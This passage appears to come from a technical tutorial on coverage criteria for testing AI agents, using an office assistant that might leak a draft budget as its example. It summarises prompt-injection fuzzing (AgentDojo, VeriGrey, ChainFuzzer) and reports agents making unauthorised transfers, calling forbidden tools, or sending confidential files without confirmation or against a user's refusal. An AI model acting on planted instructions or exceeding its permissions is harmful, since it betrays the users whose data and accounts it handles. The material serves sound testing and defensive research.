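| Test | External | Confidential | No confirmation | Sending is |
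|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Budget to Dana at the supplier, unconfirmed | true | true | true | forbidden |
| 2. Budget to Dana in finance, unconfirmed | false | true | true | allowed |
| 3. Canteen menu to Dana at the supplier, unconfirmed | true | false | true | allowed |
| 4. Budget to Dana at the supplier, confirmed | true | true | false | allowed |

Comparing test 1 with each of the others shows that every condition affects the verdict. For n conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2^n. The saving is small here but grows rapidly with n. Five flight systems examined in the tutorial contained two expressions with 36 or more conditions. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years.

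MC/DC works best if the rule is a check in the scaffold that runs before every `send_mail`. Suppose a programming mistake makes the check block every external email. Branch coverage needs only two tests of the check, for example one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, and the faulty check passes both. Test 3 exposes the fault because the check wrongly blocks the canteen menu. A mock can request `send_mail` in all four tests, so the result doesn't depend on what the model would do.

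If the rule is only an instruction to the model, the four tests are situations in which to observe the agent. Together they are still more informative than test 1 alone, which an assistant that never sends email would also pass. An assistant that sends the file in tests 2 to 4 but not in test 1 behaves as the rule requires in all four situations, though it might not have sent the file in test 1 for an unrelated reason, such as failing to find the supplier's address.

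Testers also have to decide when a combination counts as exercised. If it counts only when the agent sends the email, a safe agent can never score more than 3 of 4, because one combination requires a violation. It makes more sense to count a combination once the agent reaches a step where the three conditions hold and it could call `send_mail`. But the tester doesn't fully control the third condition. In test 1, the agent may call `ask_user`, and if the simulated user says yes, the run turns into test 4, so the simulated user has to refuse.

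A full MC/DC score doesn't mean that the agent will follow the rule in combinations nobody tested. With this particular rule, the four omitted combinations are harmless because sending is allowed in all of them. But suppose the rule forbids sending confidential content if the recipient is external or the address is a mailing list. Four tests again satisfy MC/DC:

- confidential content to one external person (forbidden)
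- confidential content to an internal mailing list (forbidden)
- confidential content to one colleague (allowed)
- harmless content to one external person (allowed)

None of them sends confidential content to an external mailing list, which could be the worst leak. In code, a check that uses "or" correctly would also block that email. A model has no such formula, so it might send the email even if it held back in the first two situations.

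One safe run of test 1 also doesn't rule out a violation on the next run, and a difference between two tests may be due to chance. If changing one condition in a program reverses the outcome, the tester can attribute the reversal to that condition, but with an agent the tester has to repeat both tests to see whether the difference persists.

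## Path coverage and its exponential growth with the length of a task

The office assistant breaks its confidentiality rule by reading the draft budget at one step and emailing it to the supplier at a later one. Path coverage can show whether a test suite has tried that combination, which counting single choices can't, because an agent's path is the whole sequence of actions in a run. The number of possible paths depends mainly on the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

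### Counting action sequences

The assistant can start with any of its five tools and continue with any of the five, which gives 25 sequences of two actions. Each further step multiplies the number by five again. An agent with b choices at each of H steps therefore has

number of action sequences = b^H

An agent that chooses among five actions at each step can produce 5^10 = 9,765,625 different sequences of ten actions. A thousand tests that each produce a different sequence would cover about 0.01 percent of them. Including runs that stop early adds relatively little, raising the total to 12,207,031 sequences of ten actions or fewer. For fifty steps, the number of full-length sequences is about 9 × 10^34.

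The formula assumes that any action can follow any other. Suppose the scaffold enforces a pause after risky actions, so that `send_mail` and `delete_file` can't directly follow each other or themselves. Let s be the number of sequences so far that end in one of the three harmless tools, and r the number that end in one of the two risky ones. One step later the numbers are

new s = 3s + 3r
new r = 2s

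because a harmless tool can follow anything, while a risky tool can follow only a harmless one. The coefficients form a small transition matrix:

```
| 3  3 |
| 2  0 |
```

Starting from s = 3 and r = 2, the total goes from 5 to 21, 93 and 405, and reaches 2,832,165 at ten steps. Each additional step soon multiplies the total by about 4.37, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix and the larger solution of λ² = 3λ + 6. The pause rule removes 71 percent of the ten-step sequences, but about 10^32 sequences of fifty steps remain.

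The number of paths grows much more slowly in a fixed workflow. If the assistant must finish all its searches before it reads anything, and all its reading before it sends anything, the three tools allow only 66 sequences of ten steps and 1,326 of fifty. The largest eigenvalue is then 1, and testers could realistically run every path. Most agents, however, can return to the same point by two different routes, which makes the growth exponential again.

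### Basis paths

The number of paths also grows exponentially in ordinary programs. A program with k successive if-statements has 2^k paths, so twenty if-statements give more than a million. Testers often test only a set of basis paths, from which they can build every other path by adding and subtracting the branches taken. For k successive if-statements, this set has k + 1 paths, so a program with twenty needs only 21.

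The storage program from the beginning, with its inputs `archived` and `expired`, has two if-statements and so needs three basis paths, such as TT, TF and FF. Adding the branches of TT and FF and subtracting those of TF leaves exactly the branches of the missing path, FT. But only FT crashes, so all three tests pass. The arithmetic gives the branches that FT takes, but it can't be used to predict what happens when the program takes them together.

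The result is worse for the assistant. A five-way choice adds four basis paths where an if-statement adds one, so a ten-step task has 10 × 4 + 1 = 41 basis paths. One valid set is a run with ten searches plus forty variations that each replace one search with another tool. A suite of these 41 runs would reach 100 percent basis path coverage, although none of them both reads a file and sends an email.

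### Arguments, replies and impossible paths

If we count only which tool is used, an email to finance and an email to the supplier are the same action. Suppose instead that the assistant can search for any of 10 terms, read or delete any of 20 files, email any of 49 addresses, or ask the user one standard question. It then has 10 + 20 + 20 + 49 + 1 = 100 choices per step, which gives 10^20 sequences of ten steps. If each action can succeed or fail, the number rises to about 10^23, even without counting differences in the emails' content.

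Larger collections of tools also increase the number of possible paths. *ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 agent trajectories that draws on 2,084 tools. Each trajectory uses only a few of them, but an agent free to choose any tool at each step could follow 4.3 million different two-step sequences.

Some of these paths are impossible, such as those where the assistant successfully reads a file after deleting the only copy. Others are possible but absurd, such as those where it asks the user the same question fifty times. A language model normally gives every continuation some probability, however small, so whether the absurd paths count depends on the minimum probability testers set. Excluding both kinds reduces the number of paths that matter, but nobody knows by how much.

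Bhardwaj therefore estimates the total in AgentAssay's measure of path coverage. One method comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they haven't seen:

estimated paths = d + f1² / (2 × f2)

Here d is the number of different paths observed, f1 the number observed exactly once and f2 the number observed exactly twice. If 200 runs produce 120 different paths, 90 of them once and 15 twice, the estimate is 120 + 8,100 / 30 = 390, and coverage is 31 percent. But in long tasks almost every run may take a new path. If no path occurs exactly twice, f2 is zero and the estimate is undefined. For agents whose developers have defined an explicit graph of allowed steps, AgentAssay can instead count the paths in the graph up to a chosen depth. In both cases a path includes the tools but not their arguments.

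### How long tasks have become

Ten steps is short for a current agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 trajectories from three benchmarks. They averaged 10 steps on BixBench (scientific data analysis), 28 on SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) and 33 on TerminalBench (command-line tasks), and the longest had 200. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) recorded an average of 42.5 agent turns in a training run on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps.

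Developers usually limit the number of steps an agent can take. According to *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), RepairAgent stops after 40 rounds, while OpenHands, another coding agent, allows up to 100. A limit makes the number of paths finite, but an agent with five choices at each of 100 steps still has about 8 × 10^69 possible paths.

Trajectories in safety benchmarks have also become longer. Those in *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) average 24 steps, compared with about 9 in ATBench and 5 in R-Judge, an earlier benchmark.

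Measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, also suggest that agents' tasks are getting longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the agent can complete with a given probability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success (confidence interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours) and about 70 minutes at 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, had a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities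 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

These hours can't be converted into steps, because METR's horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, which METR attributes largely to their taking fewer actions. They can often write a piece of code in one attempt where a person would try several versions.

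Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also argues that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Using figures Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates the 80 percent horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Even if he is right, this matters less for path coverage than for forecasts of AI progress, because an agent that fails after eighty steps may still have broken a rule in any of them.

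### The objection that agents are consistent

A sensible agent does not pick its tools at random. In Yagubyan's experiment, ten runs of the same office task produced only a few different tool sequences on average, so most of the ten million possible sequences may be irrelevant.

Information theory can take this into account. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A random choice among five equally likely tools has 2.32 bits. An agent that picks its favourite action 89 percent of the time and one alternative the other 11 percent has only 0.5 bits. If the average uncertainty is h bits per step, nearly all the probability in a long task is spread over roughly

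typical trajectories = 2^(h × H)

With h = 2.32, this gives 5^H again. The table compares that count with the one for h = 0.5 at several of the lengths above. The figures are illustrative, because the agents in these benchmarks don't have exactly five choices and nobody has shown that their uncertainty is 0.5 bits.

| Steps | Example of this length | All sequences, 5 choices | Typical trajectories, 0.5 bits |
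|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | average on BixBench | 9.8 million | 32 |
| 28 | average on SWE-bench | 4 × 10^19 | 16,384 |
| 33 | average on TerminalBench | 1 × 10^23 | 93,000 |
| 100 | limit in OpenHands | 8 × 10^69 | 10^15 |

The objection is right for short tasks, because testers can easily run an agent often enough to see most of 32 trajectories. It fails for tasks of 100 steps, where even the most probable trajectory, in which the agent takes its most likely action at every step, has a probability of 0.89^100 and would occur about once in 115,000 runs. The AppWorld training run produced 259,200 trajectories in 42 hours on 64 graphics processors. At that rate, 10^15 trajectories would take about 20 million years.

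The result is very sensitive to h. An agent with 0.1 bits of uncertainty per step, which picks its most likely action almost 99 percent of the time, has only about a thousand typical trajectories in a 100-step task, but about 10^15 in a 500-step task. Consistency slows the growth, but the number still rises exponentially unless the agent eventually stops making uncertain choices.

*Where to Search* (2025), which models an agent's search as paths through a graph, makes a related assumption that very long trajectories are relatively rare. In its experiment, language models chose moves on a two-dimensional grid, which is a weak basis for conclusions about coding agents, whose runs average around thirty steps. A rare trajectory can still leak the budget, so testing only likely trajectories means choosing to ignore the risks in unlikely ones.

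### A monitor with four states

None of this proves that testers need an exponential number of tests. Most of those 10^15 trajectories may differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the rule, such as the order of two searches. To decide whether a run has broken the confidentiality rule, nobody has to remember the whole run. A monitor, a small program that follows the run and updates its verdict after each action, needs only four states:

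| Current state | Assistant reads a confidential file | User confirms | Assistant emails an external recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing confidential read | read, unconfirmed | no change | no change |
| Read, unconfirmed | no change | confirmed | violated |
| Confirmed | read, unconfirmed | no change | read, unconfirmed |
| Violated | no change | no change | no change |

In this version, each confirmation covers one email, and reading another confidential file cancels the confirmation. The monitor is also stricter than the original rule because it treats every external email sent after the assistant has read the budget as if it contained the budget. For example, it would flag a canteen menu sent to the supplier. A monitor that inspects the content could avoid this, but would need a reliable way to recognise confidential information.

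The monitor works equally well for a run of ten steps and a run of ten thousand. Testers can combine it with an abstraction of the environment that records, for example, which of five folders is open, whether the person the assistant is writing to is external, and whether the last tool call failed. This gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 environment states. With the four monitor states there are 80 combined states, and with five possible actions in each there are 400 transitions to test, however long the task is. A ten-step test can exercise at most ten transitions, so covering all 400 takes at least forty such tests, compared with almost ten million for path coverage.

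A safe assistant can't exercise all 400 transitions. In ten of the combined states, it has read something confidential, has no confirmation and is writing to someone external, so calling `send_mail` there is the violation. Another 100 transitions start after a violation, so a safe assistant can cover at most 290 of the 400, or 72.5 percent. For the ten forbidden transitions, testers can instead count visits to the states where they start, as with MC/DC.

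They also need to count repetitions. If the assistant sends the email in 1 percent of its visits to a forbidden state, there is still a 5 percent chance that 300 visits will all miss it. Testing all ten states this thoroughly takes 3,000 visits. That total grows with the number of states but not with the length of the task.

The saving depends on one assumption: the probability of each next action must depend only on the combined state. In symbols,

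P(next action | whole context) = P(next action | combined state)

The environment must meet a similar condition: the same action in the same combined state must lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. If both conditions hold, every long run is a chain of transitions that testers have already examined, and a transition at step 500 is no more dangerous than the same one at step 5. Testers could then calculate the chance of a violation in runs longer than any they had tested.

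### What the agent remembers

A language model reads its whole context before each action, so the assumption may not hold. Suppose that at step 3 the assistant opens a message from the supplier that says "please send us budget figures as soon as you have them". At step 43, it has just read the draft budget and is writing to Dana at the supplier, and the user hasn't confirmed that it can share the file. In every test that reached this state, the assistant asked the user first. But those tests didn't include the message from step 3, and this time the assistant sends the file without asking.

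The monitor still gives the right verdict, because the rule depends on very little of the past. But the homogeneity assumption fails, because the agent behaves differently in two runs that are in the same combined state.

Testers who know about this problem can add a factor that records whether the assistant has seen an outside request for confidential information. This doubles the number of states to 160 and the number of transitions to 800. Ten such yes-or-no factors would give 81,920 states and 409,600 transitions. These counts no longer grow with the horizon, but they grow exponentially with the number of past events that can influence the agent, and the testers have to think of those events themselves.

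Long tasks are particularly likely to violate the assumption. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because one could solve them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. If an assistant handled a thousand unrelated emails and started each with an empty context, testers could study one email at a time, and the paths would not multiply. If it keeps everything in one context, an instruction in the third email could affect how it handles the nine-hundredth.

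Some safety benchmarks now include delayed effects of this kind. ATBench contains trajectories in which a risk introduced early takes effect several turns later. The failures in HINTBench arise without any attacker and can remain hidden while later decisions build on them. In one example, which closely resembles the office assistant, an agent rescheduling a meeting skips confirming the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong contact.

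Most of these trajectories are synthetic, so they show what a delayed failure looks like but not how often agents produce one. HINTBench gives some idea of how hard such failures are to trace. Wang and colleagues had language models judge completed trajectories and scored them with F1, which combines the share of failures a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 when it only had to say whether a run was unsafe. It scored 36 when it also had to identify the step where something went wrong and the exact type of failure, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. Testers therefore can't rely on such a judge to identify which earlier event their abstraction left out.

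### Windows of successive actions

Testers can compromise between covering single transitions and covering whole paths by counting every sequence of k successive actions, wherever it appears in a run. Five tools give 25 pairs, 125 triples and 625 sequences of four. The total, 5^k, doesn't depend on the horizon. Longer runs can cover more of these sequences, because a run of H steps contains H − k + 1 sequences of length k. In theory a single run of 26 steps can contain all 25 pairs, and one of 127 steps all 125 triples, but testers could arrange the exact order of actions only by replacing the model with a mock.

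Windows of consecutive actions can reveal problems that a list of single actions misses, such as an assistant deleting a file immediately after emailing it. They are also easy to record, because the scaffold can log them without any information about the model.

But a suite can cover every triple and miss a simple violation. Consider three runs:

- **Safe run A:** the assistant reads the budget, searches the mail twice and gives the user an answer.
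- **Safe run B:** it searches the mail twice and sends the supplier a note about parking.
- **Violation:** it reads the budget, searches the mail twice and sends the budget to the supplier.

The violation contains two triples. Run A already covers "read, search, search" and run B already covers "search, search, send", so the violation adds nothing to the score. With windows of four, it would count as a new sequence, but a third search between reading and sending would hide it again. In general, k − 1 searches between reading and sending are enough to hide the violation from windows of length k.

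Recording the monitor's state at the start of each window works better than making the windows longer. This gives 4 × 125 = 500 items for triples. In run B, "search, search, send" starts with nothing confidential read, whereas in the violation it starts with the budget read and unconfirmed, so the two now count separately. Testers would also have to record whether the recipient is external.

That remedy works because the monitor records the part of the history that the rule depends on. It doesn't record the supplier's request from step 3, which influenced the agent forty steps later. A window covering both steps would contain 41 actions, and there are about 5 × 10^28 possible windows of that length.

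## Tool-call coverage: tools, sequences and declared permissions

An agent's scaffold can log every tool call, so testers can count which tools, arguments, call sequences or permissions the tests cover without looking inside the model. The weakest criterion requires the tests to call each tool at least once. Stronger criteria require the tests to call each tool with each class of argument, to produce particular sequences of tool calls, or to provide evidence about every tool that each agent is allowed or forbidden to use.

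### Tools and their arguments

Tool coverage is the number of tools the agent called at least once during testing, divided by the number of tools it has. The office assistant has five tools and could reach 100 percent coverage in a single run by searching the mail for an old draft, reading it, asking the user whether anyone still needs it, deleting it and sending a colleague a note.

The denominator is usually easy to find because the scaffold gives the model a list of its tools, but it becomes uncertain if the agent can add tools during a run. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to discover and call outside tools, makes this possible. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a count of tens of thousands of servers that use the protocol.

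Testers can also calculate coverage for a single task. *One Step at a Time* (2026) uses

coverage = (expected tools that the agent called) / (expected tools)

and lists the limits of this formula. It ignores the order of the calls, their arguments and their results, and extra tools carry no penalty. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to summarise the budget, and the tester expects `search_mail` and `read_file`. An assistant that calls both and then emails the summary to the supplier scores 2 of 2. If a task has no expected tools, the score is 1 whatever the agent does.

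A stricter criterion splits each tool by the kind of argument. For the assistant, a tester might choose these classes:

| Tool | Classes | Items |
|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | any search | 1 |
| `read_file` | confidential or harmless file | 2 |
| `send_mail` | internal or external recipient, with confidential or harmless content | 4 |
| `delete_file` | the only copy or one of several | 2 |
| `ask_user` | any question | 1 |

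The list now has ten items, including an external email with confidential content. The tester knows the denominator only because somebody chose the classes. The classes are also harder to observe than a tool's name, because an email may include budget figures without any label marking them as confidential.

Whether a tool call counts as a violation can depend on its arguments. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads while it handles simulated office, messaging, travel or banking tasks. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's own check counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal with the required arguments. If the agent transfers money to an account other than the one the attacker specified, the attack counts as failed. The paper also uses a relaxed check that counts attempts with wrong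 or incomplete arguments, and that check would treat the same transfer as unsafe.

Tool names are also too coarse for blocking attacks, according to an experiment in *NOMOS* (2026). One of AgentDojo's built-in defences gives the agent only the tools it seems to need for the current task. Attacks still succeeded in 11.8 percent of 288 trials, presumably because some needed only tools that the task also needed. NOMOS instead checks each call against written rules, and no attack succeeded. It also reduced the success rate on harmless tasks by less, 8.3 percentage points compared with 20.8 for AgentDojo's defence.

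### AgentAssay's five scores

Bhardwaj published AgentAssay in March 2026 as a technical report with a single author. It combines tool coverage with four other measures:

| Measure | Formula | Can testers know the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | tools used / tools available | Yes, if the tool list is fixed |
| Decision paths | different paths seen / estimated paths | No, they estimate it or count the paths in an explicit graph up to a chosen depth |
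| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of abstract states visited | There is none; λ takes its place, and testers have to estimate it |
| Boundaries | parameter limits tested / all parameter limits | For numbers, yes; for text, somebody has to choose the extremes |
| Models | language models tested / models the agent should support | Yes, because the developers decide which models to support |

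The total number of states is unknown, so the formula for states instead uses a constant λ, the number of different abstract states that testers expect for this type of agent. But the score depends on the choice of λ. If the office assistant has twelve classes of states, a suite that visits all twelve scores only 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent, with λ set to 12, and 95 percent with λ set to 4. Bhardwaj acknowledges that testers need test runs to estimate λ before they can use it to judge their tests.

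Path coverage can fall when testing improves. In the earlier example, 200 runs gave an estimated total of 390 paths and coverage of 30.8 percent. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to 397 and coverage drops to 30.5 percent. Bhardwaj shows that this effect disappears as the number of runs grows.

Boundary coverage is based on the observation from software testing that programs often fail at the smallest and largest permitted values. A test exercises a boundary if the agent calls a tool with a value at or near one of these limits. This works for amounts of money and list lengths, but not for email addresses, which have no smallest or largest value. For the confidentiality rule, the boundary that matters is between colleagues and outsiders.

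AgentAssay's overall score is the geometric mean of its five coverage scores, which is the fifth root of their product. Bhardwaj chose it because a very low score on one measure lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Suppose a suite scores 100 percent for tools, 31 for paths, 63 for states, 30 for boundaries and 50 for models, because the testers have tried one of two intended models. The overall score is 49 percent. If they repeat the suite on the second model and the other four scores stay the same, the overall score rises to 57 percent, although the testers have learned nothing new about the agent running on the first model.

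These scores are practical to calculate because testers can use stored logs instead of running the agent again. It is less clear how useful the scores are. Bhardwaj proposes that suites with higher coverage find more faults, given "mild regularity conditions", and refers to the report's experiments for confirmation. Those experiments ran five models in three scenarios, with one configuration for coverage analysis, but the results for that analysis consist of token counts, costs and response times, with no coverage scores or numbers of faults found. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced faults are in preparation.

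### Sequences as a guide for the search

Zhang and colleagues see little use in branch coverage for exploring an agent's behaviour, so their system, VeriGrey, records sequences of tool calls instead. It uses each new sequence to guide where it searches next. Because it doesn't calculate a coverage score, it needs no denominator.

VeriGrey uses fuzzing, in which a program generates many variations of a test and runs them all, to look for planted instructions that an agent will follow. It runs the agent on an ordinary task with a planted instruction and records the tool calls in order. If the agent carries out the instruction, VeriGrey saves the test as evidence of a vulnerability. If the agent doesn't, but its sequence of calls is new, VeriGrey keeps the test and varies it later. It discards unsuccessful tests that produce a sequence already recorded.

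A kept test gets one variation if it uses a new tool, one if it contains a new transition from one tool to the next, and one if its whole sequence is new. Suppose the office assistant has so far only searched and then read. A test in which it searches, reads and then asks the user meets all three conditions, so it gets three variations. A test in which it searches twice and then reads gets two, because the repeated search is a new transition and the sequence is new.

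VeriGrey's log entries contain the tool's name and its arguments. Taken literally, this means that searching for "budget Dana" instead of "Dana budget" makes the whole sequence new, so VeriGrey would keep most of its tests. Comparing only the names would avoid this, but emails to different recipients would then count as the same call.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks. Each task had an average of 8.7 attacker goals, and the search could run the agent up to 100 times per task to try to achieve them. The score is the percentage of goals that the agent carried out at least once. They compared VeriGrey with a black-box search that ignores tool calls, keeps every test and varies each one once.

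| Model | Black-box search | VeriGrey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 points |
| Qwen 3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 points |

The paper's abstract reports "33% additional efficacy" for GPT-4.1. This is a difference in percentage points, and VeriGrey achieved almost twice as many goals as the black-box search. The tool sequences explain only part of this improvement, because VeriGrey also has a better method of rewriting the planted text.

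To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues switched off each one in turn, using GPT-4.1. The score fell from 70.7 to 59.6 percent without feedback from tool sequences and to 44.0 percent without the rewriting method, so the wording of the attack mattered more. The feedback made the biggest difference for goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, where removing it halved the score from 43.3 to 21.6 percent. These goals usually take more steps, and a search that favours new sequences tends to find longer ones.

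This is good evidence that new tool sequences can guide a search towards violations. But the setting suits the method, because an attacker's goal in AgentDojo is typically an action that the user's task doesn't call for, whereas a leak of the budget may not need a new sequence.

### A list of chains from the data flow

Listing only the sequences in which one tool's output can affect another gives a denominator for sequence coverage. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. It first searched the tools' code for operations that could cause serious damage, such as running a command or querying a database, and found 199 tools whose input could reach one. For each of these, it traced back to the tools that could supply that tool's input, either directly or through a stored file or database record. A language model then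 removed the chains that made no sense in a realistic task.

The result was 2,388 chains, or about 119 per application. That is few enough to test in full, whereas the 50 tools in an average application could form 2,500 pairs and 125,000 triples. Wu and colleagues found requests that made the agent follow the chain five times in a row for 2,213 of them, or 93 percent. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 required more than one tool. Because the method looks for chains, it may find more multi-tool vulnerabilities than other kinds, but tests of single tools probably could not have exposed those 302.

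The denominator may still be too small. Wu and colleagues checked 200 chains by hand and found 183 entirely correct, but they didn't measure how many real chains were missing from the list. Their catalogue of dangerous operations also has no entry for sending email, so the list might omit a chain from `read_file` to `send_mail`, even though the data flow is obvious.

### Permissions as a graph

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, derive the list from what the developers have declared. They study workflows, in which several agents with different tools pass work to each other. They represent each workflow as a typed graph, meaning a graph with different kinds of points and connections:

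G = (V_A, V_T, E_allow, E_restrict, E_del)

V_A is the set of agents and V_T is the set of tools. An agent can be connected to a tool it may use, a tool it may not use, or another agent to which it can hand over the conversation. The agents and these three kinds of connection give four coverage criteria: the share of agents that tests have reached, the share of allowed tools that the right agent has called, the share of restricted tools for which tests have produced evidence, and the share of handovers that have taken place. Only agents reachable from the workflow's starting point count.

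The main example is an airline customer service workflow included in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. A triage agent receives each request and passes it to either an agent that answers common questions or one that books seats.

| Type | Requirements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | triage, questions, seat booking | 3 |
| Allowed tools | questions agent may look up answers; booking agent may update seats | 2 |
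| Restricted tools | triage may use neither tool; the other two agents may not use each other's | 4 |
| Handovers | from triage to each of the other agents, and back | 4 |

The workflow therefore has 13 requirements. Testers can calculate this number exactly, and it doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh extracted the graphs of ten workflows from published code, most of them demonstrations or research projects. The graphs contain 403 requirements in total: 49 agents, 65 allowed tools, 248 restricted tools and 41 handovers. For each requirement they tested, gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a request meant to trigger it without naming the tool or agent. If the log didn't show the intended event, the model tried again with information about what had happened, up to five times. The same model ran the agents, and stand-ins replaced the real tools.

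One requirement took four attempts to cover. An assistant was supposed to hand over to a Spanish-speaking colleague, but when the user asked for help in Spanish, it answered in Spanish itself. It handed over only when the user asked to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish. An uncovered requirement can therefore mean that the agent found a good alternative.

| Criterion | Requirements | Observed in a test |
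|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| Handovers | 41 | 31 (76%) |
| Restricted tools | 248 | 23 (9%) |

The abstract gives different figures for the first two rows, 54 of 75 and 36 of 48. The figures here come from the paper's tables, where the individual workflow results add up to these totals. They are from a single run, so another run could produce somewhat different numbers.

In the four simplest workflows, the tests triggered every allowed tool that was at most one handover from the start. They often missed tools that were two handovers away, or tools of agents whose jobs overlapped. In one investment workflow, they triggered only 13 of 24 allowed tools, but many of the other 11 were handovers that the extraction program had mistakenly listed as tools. The test system couldn't call these, so no test suite could have reached 100 percent coverage.

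Kahani and Bagherzadeh emphasise that full coverage doesn't show that the answers are correct or safe. In another test of the customer service workflow, they made the tools return garbled data. The agent sometimes replied with plausible but invented content, and the test still passed. It checked only that the agent had called the tool, hadn't crashed, had given a substantial reply and hadn't revealed the raw error message.

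### An obedient agent scores zero

Restricted tools are harder to score than the other items because the ideal agent never uses them. The criterion's definition therefore counts a restricted tool as tested if there is explicit evidence about the restriction, such as a blocked call or a recorded refusal. A log that merely contains no call is not enough. In the experiment, however, Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a restricted tool only if the agent attempted to call it, and they point out that this makes a lower score better.

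An agent that always obeys would therefore score 0 of 248 however well it was tested, and so would any untested agent. Suppose a request is meant to tempt the questions agent to change a passenger's seat, and no forbidden call follows. The questions agent may have had the chance and declined. The triage agent may have sent the request straight to seat booking, so the questions agent never saw it. Or the request may have been too vague for any agent to need the tool. The result is zero in all three cases, but only the first is evidence that the questions agent respects the restriction.

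Such a zero can be misleading. The customer service workflow scored 0 of 4, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh list it among the workflows without violations. But in the test designed to get the booking agent to look up an answer, the triage agent tried to use the lookup tool, which neither agent is allowed to use. Kahani and Bagherzadeh didn't count this as a violation because the test was aimed at a different agent. They recorded it as an "off-target" attempt and took it as proof that the logging works. Under their own formula, which counts an item if any test in the suite exercised it, the score would have been at least 1 of 4.

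Testers can avoid much of the confusion by reporting separately how often the agent had the opportunity and how often it took it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) does something similar in a small banking experiment based on AgentDojo. In six runs with planted instructions, the agent made four unauthorised (simulated) transfers. In the other two runs, it made no tool calls and never read the instruction. The paper doesn't count these two runs as resistance, which leaves four transfers in four opportunities. Counting them would have given a resistance rate of one third.

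*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) makes the opportunity easier to recognise by offering the agent only tools that can do the job, some of which have more power than the job requires. The tester learns something about the agent's preference whichever tool it calls. A tester could similarly offer the questions agent a permitted way to help with the seat alongside the forbidden one, and count the restriction as tested when the agent chooses between them.

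Testers can separately check whether the scaffold blocks forbidden calls by replacing the model with a mock that requests all 248 restricted tools. The scaffold should reject every request. This test could reach 100 percent coverage even with a safe agent. The agent's tendency to make forbidden calls is better expressed as a rate.

### Restrictions nobody wrote and permissions nobody uses

The 248 restricted agent-tool pairs make up more than 60 percent of all the requirements, and few of them seem to be deliberate safety rules. In each of the ten workflows, the allowed and restricted pairs add up to the number of agents multiplied by the number of tools, so every tool that a workflow doesn't give to an agent counts as restricted for that agent. The largest workflow has 12 agents and 12 tools. Of the 144 possible pairs, 12 are allowed and 132 are restricted.

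A violation in this sense can be harmless. In one case, a user asked about recent viral posts, and a social media agent answered using a web search tool that belonged to another agent. This finding is useful to developers who want a clear division of labour, but the violation counts as much as one in which an agent deletes customer records.

The list of granted permissions can also be too long. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis of cloud services in which users and programs had used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. These figures aren't about AI agents, but an agent that inherited such permissions would have the same excess. A suite of realistic tasks would then have very low coverage, and testers could raise it only by inventing tasks for access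 that nobody uses.

It may be better to remove the permissions. *Aletheia* (2026) presents a way to find unnecessary ones for coding agents. It runs a task with all the permissions that the agent's instructions request, then runs it again from the same starting point with one permission removed. If the final result is just as good, the task didn't need that permission. The agent may notice that it was denied access and find another way. Another task could still need the permission, so one comparison isn't enough to justify removing it. But each permission that developers remove shortens the list, which raises coverage without new tests. The higher score reflects a real improvement in this case, because the agent can do less damage.

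### The same tools with a different verdict

Four runs of the office assistant provide a simple test of all these criteria. In each run, the assistant reads the draft budget and later sends it to someone.

- **Run A:** it sends the budget to Dana in finance (allowed).
- **Run B:** it sends the budget to Dana at the supplier without asking (violation).
- **Run C:** it asks the user, who says yes, and sends the budget to the supplier (allowed).
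- **Run D:** it asks the user, who says no, and sends the budget to the supplier anyway (violation).

A criterion can help to find a violation only if the violation exercises something that the corresponding allowed run does not.

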